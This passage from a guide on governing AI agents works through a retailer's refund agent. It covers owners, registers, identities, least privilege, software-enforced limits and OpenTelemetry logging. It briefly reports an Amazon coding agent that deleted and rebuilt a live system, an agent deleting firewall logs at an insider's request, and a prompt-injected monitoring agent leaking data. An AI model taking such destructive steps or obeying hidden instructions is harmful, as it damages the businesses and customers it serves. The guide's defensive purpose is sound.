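A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. IMDA then advises looking for an alternative, building the agent in-house or narrowing its task, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data. The pharmaceutical company MSD narrows the task by default, allowing agents built into purchased software to act only within that supplier's own platform. The supplier has tested its agent there, but may not have tested what happens when it acts in other companies' systems.

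Australia's addendum likewise tells agencies to define accountability for data that passes to or from outside systems, and to monitor agents and tools that third parties run. A supplier can handle much of the recording and some of the interventions, but the retailer still needs someone on its own staff who is accountable to customers.

### What an overseer needs

Any agent's overseer needs what Article 26 requires for high-risk systems: competence, training, authority and support, which has to include enough time.

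A competent overseer mainly needs to know the work the agent does. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge its code. Someone overseeing an agent that handles refunds needs to know the refund policy and what a false damage claim looks like. Training then covers the agent's typical faults, such as relying on an outdated policy. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, trains its users to recognise when agents misread an unconventional career.

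Overseers can also lose the skills they need. The Canadian guide warns that people who hand decisions to agents may become slower to notice problems, and suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand for comparison. The retailer could have its staff decide 20 refund requests a week without seeing the agent's answer.

The guide also calls for a plan for how much oversight the agent will need and what resources the department will provide for it. Reviewing the 50 daily refunds above $200 takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. But the refunds arrive around the clock, about one every 29 minutes, so the retailer must either have reviewers working at night or let overnight customers wait until morning.

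An overseer who has no authority to act can only observe. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. A support system limited each participant to six, four, two or one of the six listed actions, and in the last situation every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, so a few real options seem to be enough for overseers to feel responsible.

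The participants were not professional overseers, and their feelings do not determine who is responsible. But Faas and colleagues connect the result to two conditions philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility: a person must have contributed to the outcome and understood the situation well enough. They also warn against "pseudo-choices", options that appear on screen but cannot solve the problem. For a refund approver, leaving the request unanswered is a pseudo-choice. The approver needs to be able to reject the payment, change the amount or send the case for investigation.

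### Can a named person become a scapegoat?

Naming a responsible person could give an organisation someone to blame for a system that person cannot control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

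One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, yet early headlines blamed human error.

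In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's original safety features, including automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. Elish infers that moral crumple zones, in which an operator with little control takes the blame, are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. Her cases show how the pattern arises, but they are too few and too famous to establish how common it is.

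Experiments suggest that people often blame someone other than the deployer for harm involving AI. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. At first they could assign fault to the AI system, and 36% did. They then learned that the system is not a legal person and had to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or to the person using the system. The range is too wide for a firm estimate, but the deployer did not take on all the blame first assigned to the AI.

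*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to a story reduced the blame placed on the human user, while judgements of the AI hardly changed. An accident report that lists everyone with control over the system may therefore keep the operator from taking all the blame.

A recent outage at Amazon shows that operator error can be hard to separate from organisational error. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had the same permissions as its operator and could act without the second approval that such changes normally require.

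Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. Yet it then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The access controls may well have been the immediate cause, but the company also decides who checks them. The phrase "user error" directs attention to one person, even though Amazon responded by changing a rule for everyone. This is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because Amazon did not publicly blame a named engineer.

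The objection is strongest when the named person is a reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who reviews 300 proposals from an agent each day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. The book treats this reviewer's routine approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed. It argues that accountability stays with the organisation under EU data protection law, although no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation and the reviewer of its agent.

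The objection is weaker against an owner with power over the agent. Nobody controls each output of a language model, but an owner who can lower the refund limit, hire more approvers or withdraw the agent controls how much damage a bad output can do. Leaving the post empty would not protect junior staff, because blame could still fall on whoever was nearest to the failure. The retailer should therefore appoint someone who can switch the agent off without asking permission. That person may be too senior to read traces, so the product team has to report problems in terms the owner can act on.

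### Records that let someone demand a remedy

An owner must also answer to the people the agent affects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines how much public documents reveal about the controls this requires. Shi and DiFranzo chose 63 documents with enough technical detail to assess: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One coder judged whether each control was clearly visible, partly visible, unclear or absent.

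| Control | What the coder looked for | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | The tools or systems through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | Event records, histories or similar evidence | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | A pause or review before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent check | A checker separate from the agent, or one using different evidence | 4 | 36 |
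| Recovery | A way to undo, pause, compensate for or repair an effect | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | A way for a person to challenge an action and get a review or remedy | 1 | 28 |

Many documents mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when the review took place or what staff could undo. The choice of documents partly explains this, since a research paper on tool use has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the 17 other sources showed the same pattern. Of these, 11 were clear about tools and 9 about traces, while no more than one was clear about any of the other four controls. No second coder checked the judgements, and the study measures what organisations publish rather than what they do. Even so, a deployer will probably have to ask a supplier about these controls directly.

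Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace, which records what happened, from accountability evidence, which also shows who authorised the action, under which policy, and who is responsible for it. Accountability evidence links these facts to a procedure for challenging the action and having it put right.

Suppose the agent refuses to refund the cracked kettle. The trace shows that it viewed the photograph, applied a rule and closed the case. To challenge the refusal, the customer needs a case number, the rule the agent applied, and a way to reach a person who can overturn the decision. Someone who received the kettle as a gift may need the same things, even though they never dealt with the agent. More detailed logging would not provide any of these, and it could expose more data about customers and staff.

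### A responsibility table for the refund agent

The retailer makes its head of customer service the accountable owner, because that person sets the refund policy, controls the budget for approvers and can switch the agent off. The deputy head is the delegate. The table below lists possible events rather than teams, so that readers can see any event that no team covers.

| Event | Who answers for it | Who keeps it visible | Who can intervene |
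|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly pays a refund of up to $200 | Head of customer service | Product team | Shift supervisor, who can pause the agent |
| The agent proposes a wrong refund above $200 | Head of customer service | Product team | Approver on duty, who can reject or change it |
| A supplier's sub-agent misreads a photograph | Head of customer service | Supplier, with the product team able to see its logs | Product team, which can disconnect the sub-agent |
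| An attacker uses the agent's credentials | Head of customer service | Cybersecurity team | Cybersecurity team, which can revoke them |
| The agent wrongly refuses a refund | Head of customer service | Product team | Nobody |

The last row has a gap because the $200 checkpoint applies only to payments. No person reviews refusals, and a customer who replies to the refusal email reaches the same agent. The product team has a complete trace of every refusal but no authority to pay. Nobody had noticed the gap because the retailer was watching for lost money, and a wrongful refusal does not appear as a loss in the payment records.

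To close the gap, the retailer authorises customer service staff to overturn refusals, and names them in the empty cell. Each refusal email now gives a case number, the rule the agent applied and a way to reach these reviewers. The reviewers examine the order and the photograph themselves instead of relying on the agent's summary. The product team keeps the records for as long as a customer may object, and tells the head of customer service each month how many refusals the reviewers overturned. If eight customers a day object and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviewers need two hours a day, which the retailer adds to the staff rota.

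## Registering agents and limiting what they can do

The retailer could assign responsibility for its refund agent because it knew the agent existed. But it may not know about an agent that someone in marketing connected to the customer database. That agent has no owner, and nobody reads its records. IMDA calls uncontrolled growth in the number of agents "agent sprawl". Without central management, an organisation can lose track of where its agents came from, and older agents may communicate badly with newer ones.

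To limit what its agents can do, a deployer finds the agents it already has, enters each in a register, gives each an identity and then sets its permissions. The order matters because software can enforce an agent's permissions only if it can check the agent's identity, and that identity is of little use if nobody has recorded whose agent it is.

### Finding the agents already in use

A deployer can look for agents by checking records such as invoices from AI vendors, network traffic to the companies that host models, and access keys that its own systems have issued. It should also check purchased software, because a supplier may have added an agent in an update.

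Agents on employees' own computers are the hardest to find. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that these agents often run under the employee's account, so they can impersonate the employee and are difficult to manage centrally. The retailer has to ask its staff about them, and staff will answer more honestly if reporting an agent does not automatically mean losing it.

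Singapore's government and the US Marine Corps are building registers of AI agents. Singapore's will track the owners and activities of agents across the public service, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). It is part of a suite that also offers approved AI tools, which some officers were testing in June. Because staff want these tools, they have a reason to cooperate with the tracking. The Marine Corps hopes that its register will reduce the number of agents and show who has which, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*.

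### What a register entry contains

IMDA recommends one central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity and permissions. The Government of Canada asks departments to document each agent's data, tools and actions, and to show users a short, plain-language list of what it can and cannot do. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests documenting the actions and decisions for which each agent is responsible. The retailer combines these in its entry for the refund agent:

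| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | refund-agent-01, with its own cryptographic key |
| Purpose | Decide customers' refund requests |
| Accountable owner | Head of customer service; deputy head as delegate |
| Acts for | Customer service department, or a named clerk who passes it a case |
| Model | Name, version and date of the last change |
| Data | Orders, deliveries, photographs, earlier refunds, refund policy |
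| Tools | Seven that read; three that pay, send email and close cases |
| Sub-agents | One, which checks photographs and belongs to a supplier |
| Summary for users | Can pay refunds up to $200 without approval. Cannot change orders, prices or customer accounts |
| Expiry | The right to pay refunds ends after 90 days unless the owner renews it |
| Status | Active |

Canada's guide advises reassessing the risks whenever an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. Anyone who edits those fields in the agent's register entry should therefore start a review.

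### Comparing the register with the agents that are running

A register goes out of date as soon as someone starts an agent without registering it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend periodically reconciling the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key it does not list.

Suppose the retailer's register lists 14 agents, while its access records show 15 agent identities active in the past month. Twelve appear in both. The retailer blocks the three unregistered agents until someone claims them and completes a register entry for each. It asks the owners of the two idle agents whether they still need them. If not, it shuts the agents down and removes their access, because the Digital Transformation Agency warns in its guidance that agents can otherwise keep "lingering access". For the 12 matches, it compares the permissions in force with those in the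 register, since someone may have widened them to fix an urgent problem.

This comparison finds only agents that have their own identity. An agent that uses an employee's login is not included in the count of 15, and the rule against unregistered agents does not stop it, because the employee is allowed access. A perfect match is therefore weak evidence of control unless the retailer also prevents agents from using human logins. The register also cannot cover customers' agents. NIST notes that a company may struggle to tell such an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password with it.

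### Why shared credentials destroy attribution

An agent identity is a unique, verifiable identifier that ties each action to one agent and to the person or unit it acts for. ASD's ACSC recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The agent's harness signs each request with a secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature with a matching public key. Only a holder of the secret key can produce the signature, so it is harder to fake than a name such as "refund-agent-01" in a log. The key should stay in the harness and out of the text the model reads, because the model could copy anything in that text into an email.

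A shared account doesn't prove which program made a payment. If the refund agent and the bookkeeping software both sign in to the payment system as "finance-service" with the same password, the kettle refund appears as "finance-service, $48, 14:02", whichever program issued it.

Staff can match the payment requests in the harness's own log to the payment records by time and amount, which helps a little. But a payment without a match may have come from the bookkeeping software or from an intruder who copied the password. Blocking the account in an emergency would also stop the bookkeeping.

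NIST has similar objections to API keys and bearer tokens, two common credentials for software. An API key is in effect a long password, and a bearer token works for whoever presents it. Neither proves who is using it, and developers often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some newer protocols require whoever presents a token to prove they also hold a secret key tied to it, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

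### Recording who passed authority to whom

Attributing an action is harder when several parties take part in it. Suppose a clerk takes the kettle complaint by phone and passes it to the refund agent, which sends the photograph to the supplier's sub-agent. IMDA advises organisations to record such delegations clearly. ASD's ACSC would prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

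| Step | Authority | What the retailer records |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk passes the case to the refund agent | Decide this case and pay up to $100, the clerk's own limit | Both identities, the case, the limit, the start and expiry times |
| Refund agent passes the photograph to the sub-agent | View one photograph for ten minutes | Both agents' identities, the photograph, the expiry time, a reference to the clerk's grant |
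| Refund agent calls the payment system | Pay $48 for this order | The agent's identity, the clerk it acts for, the order, the amount, the permission that allowed the payment |

The reference to the clerk's grant links the steps. Without it, the retailer could see that the sub-agent had viewed an image, but not which case it was for or who had authorised it.

The $100 limit follows from Singapore's rule of thumb that users should not give an agent more authority than they hold. If this clerk asks the refund agent to refund a $150 coffee machine, the clerk's $100 limit applies instead of the usual $200, and the agent has to refer the case to someone with more authority. The refund agent also can't give the sub-agent more authority than it has for that case.

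If the payment system checked only the agent's limit, the clerk could use the agent to make a $150 payment that they could not make directly. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which a user with few privileges works through an agent with many. In one of the Five Eyes scenarios, an organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch on all devices and, in the same message, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

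The organisation could have checked the insider's permissions as well as the agent's, but an attacker who impersonated an administrator would pass that check. Removing the agent's access to the logs protects them no matter who sends the request, and an agent that installs patches does not need to delete logs.

The retailer has to apply Singapore's rule carefully to customers' requests. Customers have no authority to pay refunds, yet the agent pays them when customers ask. It does so on behalf of the customer service department, with permissions based on its role, which IMDA allows. The rule restricts staff who delegate authority, so it doesn't protect the retailer against a dishonest customer, and the retailer needs limits on the agent itself.

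### Why existing sign-on systems handle agents badly

An employee typically signs in once a day and receives a fixed set of permissions for their job. IMDA explains that agents may need narrower permissions that change with the task, the context and the risk. The refund agent might handle one case for a clerk with a $100 limit and the next for the department with a $200 limit. Sign-on systems also assume one person per account, and they have difficulty when an agent starts sub-agents that need some of its authority.

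Parts of a solution exist. NIST recommends starting from established standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets one program get limited access to another on a user's behalf. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more precise permissions, such as "refund up to $48 on this order" instead of "use the payment system". Developers are also working on transaction tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of agents so that each agent has narrower authority than the one before it.

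No finished standard combines these parts for agents. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

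Governments have the same problem with their own agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In November a Singaporean minister told Parliament that the country was still developing safeguards and standards for wider adoption, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). A deployer can start without a unified identity system or finished standards, since separate keys, short expiry times and a register all work with current technology.

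### Giving an agent only what its task needs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools, data and permissions that its task needs. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the whole web. Canada's guide recommends giving agents read-only access by default where possible, and letting them edit or act only for the step that requires it. Only three of the refund agent's ten tool calls need more than read access.

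An agent with read-only access can still cause harm. In one of Canada's cases, a monitoring agent scans documents, follows instructions hidden in one of them and exposes sensitive information. The guide's safeguards include a short list of permitted actions, approved sources and no external sharing by default. If the refund agent could read every customer's record and email any address, an attacker could use it to steal the customer database without changing any entries. The retailer should let the agent read only the records for the open case.

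Permissions should also expire. ASD's ACSC recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The refund agent's general permission to pay refunds lasts 90 days, but the retailer can issue a separate 15-minute credential for each case. Someone who steals that credential can access only one case, for at most 15 minutes. The agent must not be able to extend these periods, and ASD's ACSC advises against letting any agent change its own privileges.

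Narrow permissions can make agents less useful. Stability Solutions, a technology company in IMDA's case studies, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate teams, for instance by warning engineers that an upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. Its first agent for outsiders has access only to a selected dataset, and employees vet messages before the agent receives them. The distinction is reasonable because outsiders can send the external agent malicious instructions directly. But an internal agent that reads incoming email or websites can also receive malicious instructions, and wide access makes a successful attack more damaging.

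Least privilege can also increase the number of agents. IMDA advises against one "all-powerful" agent and prefers several with narrow roles, each of which needs a register entry and an owner. Agents that operate a whole computer and browser are harder to limit, because they can do almost anything a person could do there. A list of permitted tools would contain only one item, so the deployer has to restrict the account, files and websites available on that computer.

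### Checking permissions at every call

A permission that was correct when an agent started may be wrong an hour later. If the refund agent checks its permissions only at start-up, and the head of customer service lowers its limit from $200 to $20 at noon, the agent keeps applying the old limit until someone restarts it, which might be weeks later if it works around the clock.

In a Five Eyes scenario involving a support agent and a scheduling component, the organisation gives the component broad access at start-up without a thorough review. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should require a new check for each request.

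ASD's ACSC recommends a central policy decision point, a service that approves or denies each request. For the kettle refund, the service would receive the agent's identity, the clerk's identity, the order number and the amount. It would check them against current permissions and return "allow" or "deny". Ordinary software could easily check all of the agent's tool calls. If the service fails, the payment tool should block payments, so an outage would stop refunds until staff restored the service or took over the cases.

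Frequent checks do not fix a permission that is too broad. If the organisation in the scenario had checked every request against the component's original access rights, many of the attacker's requests would still have passed. It needed both narrower rights and a check on each request.

### Limits in software and limits in prompts

The $200 limit holds reliably only if the payment tool enforces it. An instruction in the prompt is quicker to write and can cover situations nobody has written rules for, but the agent may disregard it after a long conversation or a manipulative message from a customer.

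In version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, IMDA generally prefers limits that software enforces, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent should not use a tool, the deployer should block access to it instead of asking the agent to avoid it. If the agent must follow a fixed procedure, building the sequence into the workflow is more reliable than describing it in a prompt. IMDA adds that limits in prompts tend to vary between users, while a system-level limit can be the same for everyone.

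Terminal 3, a data privacy company, applies this approach to payroll in one of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, its human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salary plus a buffer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that fall outside it. This would stop a transfer of ten times the usual amount, but a small overpayment within the buffer could still go through.

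IMDA prefers model-based safeguards where fixed rules cannot define the risk well, as with harmful content that takes many forms. For example, a rule can restrict who receives the refund agent's emails, but no list of forbidden words would catch every insulting or misleading sentence, so a second model could check the drafts. For planning, IMDA suggests prompting an agent to summarise its understanding of a task and ask for clarification before it proceeds. Because these methods are less reliable than fixed rules, the framework recommends adding monitoring or human review to catch failures.

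### What the refund agent's limits rule out

The retailer enforces the following permissions outside the model. Refunds above $200 still go to a checkpoint.

| Tool | Permission | Errors ruled out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case, order, delivery, refund and photograph records | Read only, for the open case | Changing an order; reading other customers' records | Misreading a delivery date or photograph |
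| Refund policy | Read only, current version | Using an old policy | Misapplying the current policy |
| Payment | Once per item, to the original payment method, up to the price paid; no more than $60,000 a day without approval | Duplicate refunds; paying a stranger; paying $4,800 for a $48 kettle | Paying a false claim |
| Email | One message per decision, to the address on the order | Mass emails; sending data to an outsider | Sending the right customer wrong information |
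| Case closure | Only the open case, after a recorded decision | Closing other customers' cases | Closing a case after a wrongful refusal |

The daily cap limits the total loss from refunds that fall under the $200 limit. The agent's 950 smaller refunds usually total $47,500 a day, but if an attacker raised each one to just under $200, they would total nearly $190,000. A cap of $60,000 leaves room for a busy day and stops such an attack at less than a third of that amount.

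Most of the remaining errors are errors of judgement. If a customer sends a photograph of someone else's broken kettle, the refund can satisfy every limit because the order exists, the amount is correct and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. Mistakes in 2% of the smaller refunds would cost the retailer about $950 a day without exceeding any limit. Wrongly refusing refunds would not exceed a limit either.

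The errors in the "ruled out" column are ruled out only if the limits are configured correctly. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA advises deployers to attempt forbidden actions before launch. The retailer's testers should try to pay $201 without approval, refund the same kettle twice and email an address that is not on the order. They should send these requests both through the agent and directly to the tools, because the software limit isn't tested if the model doesn't make the request.

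## Recording what agents do

Errors within the refund agent's limits, such as paying a false claim, look like ordinary work when they happen. Staff can correct them later only if the retailer recorded enough at the time, because running the task again may not reproduce the error.

### What belongs in the log

The Government of Canada advises departments to log the tools an agent used, the actions it took, the approvals people gave, and key inputs and outputs. ASD's ACSC adds exchanges between agents, changes to identities and privileges, and the information the agent retrieved. For the refund agent, this includes the version of the refund policy, since a refusal that looks wrong today may have been correct under last month's policy.

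The log should include failed calls too. When the payment tool rejects a refund of $201, no money moves, but the retailer should know that the agent tried to issue it. The retailer also needs a record of the agent's memory. If the agent saves a note during one case that a courier often damages glass, the note could influence another decision weeks later. According to the Australian Government addendum, agencies should keep agents' memory auditable and capture the prompts that agents write, along with inputs and outputs throughout the workflow.

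The harness should write one log entry before any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, and another with the outcome. If it records a payment only after making it, a crash in between leaves the payment without a record. The retailer can also have the payment tool refuse any request whose first entry has not reached the log. An outage of the log would then stop refunds, just as an outage of the policy decision point would.

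### One refund as a trace

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $240 blender that arrived with a cracked jug. A person has to approve the refund because it is above $200. The table shows eight entries from the trace, leaving out the calls to the model and six of the ten tool calls.

| Entry | Time | Identity | Parent | Tool | Outcome | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | refund-agent-01 | None | None (task starts) | Customer's request received | Not needed |
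| 2 | 14:02:11 | refund-agent-01 | 1 | Order records | Blender, $240 | Not needed |
| 3 | 14:02:20 | refund-agent-01 | 1 | Photograph check | Passed to the supplier's sub-agent | Not needed |
| 4 | 14:02:23 | photo-check-02 | 3 | Image viewer | Crack found in jug | Not needed |
| 5 | 14:02:38 | refund-agent-01 | 1 | Payment | $240 refund held | Required |
| 6 | 14:19:30 | Approver 17 | 5 | Approval screen | $240 approved | Given |
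| 7 | 14:19:32 | refund-agent-01 | 5 | Payment | $240 paid to original card | See entry 6 |
| 8 | 14:19:47 | refund-agent-01 | 1 | Email | Decision sent to customer | Not needed |

All eight entries have the same trace number. Each also has its own number and the number of its parent, the entry that led to it. Software can use these numbers to draw the task as a tree, with the photograph check on one branch and the payment on another.

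Timestamps alone would not be enough to link the entries. The retailer receives a request every 86 seconds on average, so about 12 other cases would begin while this one was open. The supplier's clock may also differ from the retailer's by a few seconds, so the sub-agent could appear to have found the crack before anyone sent it the photograph.

The link to entry 4 exists only if the refund agent sends the trace number and the number of entry 3 with the photograph, and the sub-agent copies both into its own log. ASD's ACSC describes what can happen without such links. In its scenario, several agents jointly approve payments, with one planning, another retrieving information and a third executing. When a payment is wrong, the fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused the error.

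Entry 6 identifies the person who approved the payment. It should include the amount, order and evidence shown on the approver's screen, because the word "approved" alone would not protect an approver who had seen a different amount from the one paid.

### OpenTelemetry and its conventions for agents

If the retailer and its supplier name these fields differently, someone has to translate between them before the two logs can be combined. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, offers a common format for software records and a set of agreed field names called semantic conventions. The alternative is often a monitoring vendor's own names. Groves (2026) warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that these names tie a company to one product, because switching means adding the recording code again.

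OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. Each span has a start, an end and named attributes. In the example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the top span in an agent's trace is `invoke_agent`, which covers the whole task. Below it are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. An ordinary request to the refund agent would therefore produce 21 spans: one for the task, ten for model calls and ten for tool calls.

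The attributes come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Several of them match what the retailer needs:

| What the retailer wants to know | Attribute |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and in which version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Which conversation the step belongs to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| What kind of step it was | `gen_ai.operation.name` |
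| Which model the harness asked for | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Which model answered | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| What went wrong, if the step failed | `error.type` |
| What text the model received | `gen_ai.input.messages`, only if switched on |

Separate attributes for the requested model and the model that answered can reveal when a supplier has replaced a model without notice, since the name of the model that answered may change while the requested name stays the same. OpenTelemetry's list of operations doesn't include human approval, and the retailer has to add its own fields for the approver and for the clerk or department the agent acted for.

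The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. The old page now holds only a notice that they are no longer maintained there (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that everything in the new repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December, so names can still change.

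One name seems to have changed already. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a provider can cache some of them to avoid processing them again. On OpenTelemetry's older page, the field for the number of tokens written to the cache is `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's code has `cache_write` in place of `cache_creation`. A search for the old name would find nothing in the new records and give no error. Holloran advises keeping the recording software at one version. The retailer should also store the version with each record, since six months of logs may contain several.

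Even when a field's name is stable, its meaning can differ between providers. Holloran notes that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, while Anthropic counts them separately. If a call sends 30,000 tokens and 27,000 come from the cache, OpenAI reports 30,000 input tokens and Anthropic reports 3,000. A retailer that copied both figures into the same field would badly misjudge its costs.

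Vendors are adopting the format anyway. In October, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Developers can send traces from agents that Anthropic hosts to the monitoring tools they already use. Several coding agents also export records in the format, though some send only separate events and totals rather than complete traces.

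A deployer should still check which part of the system produces the records. Wang, whose company sells a gateway that sits between agents and models, points out that a gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it. If the refund agent's harness looked up an order in a local database, the gateway would have no record of the lookup. The harness needs its own code to record such steps.

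### How much storage the records need

A record of one tool call, with its identities, times, outcome and a few values, might take 2 KB. The refund agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, so their records would take 20 MB a day. The text that goes into a model call is far longer. At 120 KB per call, the text for 10,000 model calls would take 1.2 GB a day.

The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Over 183 days, or about six months, the tool-call records take up 3.7 GB and the model calls 220 GB, and an ordinary laptop could hold both.

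Much of the 220 GB is repetition. The harness sends the whole case back to the model at every step, so the tenth call repeats nearly everything in the first nine. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take 65 KB, and the customer's message and each later step add 10 KB. The first call is 75 KB and the tenth is 165 KB, so the ten calls average 120 KB and total 1,200 KB per case. Only 100 KB is new text about the case. If the harness stores each version of the instructions and tool descriptions once, and each addition once, a day's records shrink from 1.2 GB to 100 MB, and 183 days take about 18 GB.

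Software can put the pieces back together and reproduce the exact text of any call, so nothing is lost. ASD's ACSC recommends storage-efficient logging in general terms, provided it does not lose critical information. Companies often discard ordinary software's records at random to save money, but doing so with agents' records fails that condition. If the retailer kept one trace in ten and eight customers a day objected to a refusal, it would have a trace for fewer than one of them a day on average. Sampling software often decides whether to keep a step's record when the step starts, before anyone can know whether it will matter.

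### Why reading the records is harder than storing them

A day's model calls contain roughly 200 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 13,000 hours to read them. If repeated text were removed, reading the rest would still take about 1,100 hours, and a single case would take over an hour.

Agent logs can be hard to use as well as long. ASD's ACSC describes them as often repetitive, loosely structured or unnecessary for effective oversight. An investigator who wants to know why the agent treated a delivery as late may have to search through policy text, tool descriptions and several copies of the order to find one date. OpenTelemetry says that many monitoring products display prompts and replies as raw data, full of brackets and field names.

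Both Canada's guide and the Five Eyes guidance therefore call for logs that people can understand. For the refund agent, the retailer can generate the eight-line table from the recorded fields and let staff open the full text behind any line. Software that follows fixed rules should fill in the table, because a language model writing the summaries could leave out an important step, and staff would have to read the full text to notice.

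### Recording everything or only selected values

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, replies and tool arguments unless the deployer chooses to record them. Canada's guide similarly recommends that, by default, departments log each tool call's time and outcome, the tool's name and the type of each parameter (a value passed to the tool). It recommends that departments log the raw values only when oversight, security or program integrity requires them, and then under their privacy and security controls.

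Under the strictest version of this rule, the log entry for the blender would show that the payment tool succeeded at 14:19:32 and that the call included an order number and an amount, but not their values. The retailer can't find a wrong payment from that entry, so it has to rely on Canada's exception and record both values. It has less reason to record the customer's name and address, which can already be looked up from the order number.

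The Five Eyes agencies want more. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, and lists user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Software could monitor the text of a case without storing it, but the agencies also ask for comprehensive logs, and a security investigator has good reason to want the text. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions that make the agent pay a false claim, the message is the main evidence of the attack, and a log that keeps only parameter types would show a normal payment.

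The argument against keeping everything is that the log becomes a second customer database with weaker protection. The limits described earlier let the agent read only the records for the open case. A full log collects those records for all 1,000 cases a day, or 183,000 in six months, and anyone with access to the log can search them. Customers explaining a return may mention an illness or a divorce, and their photographs may show their homes. The log also records how long each staff approver took over every case. Holloran warns that the company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than its own database.

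Sensitive values can also enter a log by accident. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a program with a password in its launch command. The recording software copied the whole command into every span and sent it to the bank's monitoring vendor. Kröhling's company, which sells tools that detect such leaks, changed the details to protect the bank, so outsiders cannot check the story. The mechanism is plausible, though, and turning off the recording of prompts and replies would not have prevented the leak, because the password was in neither.

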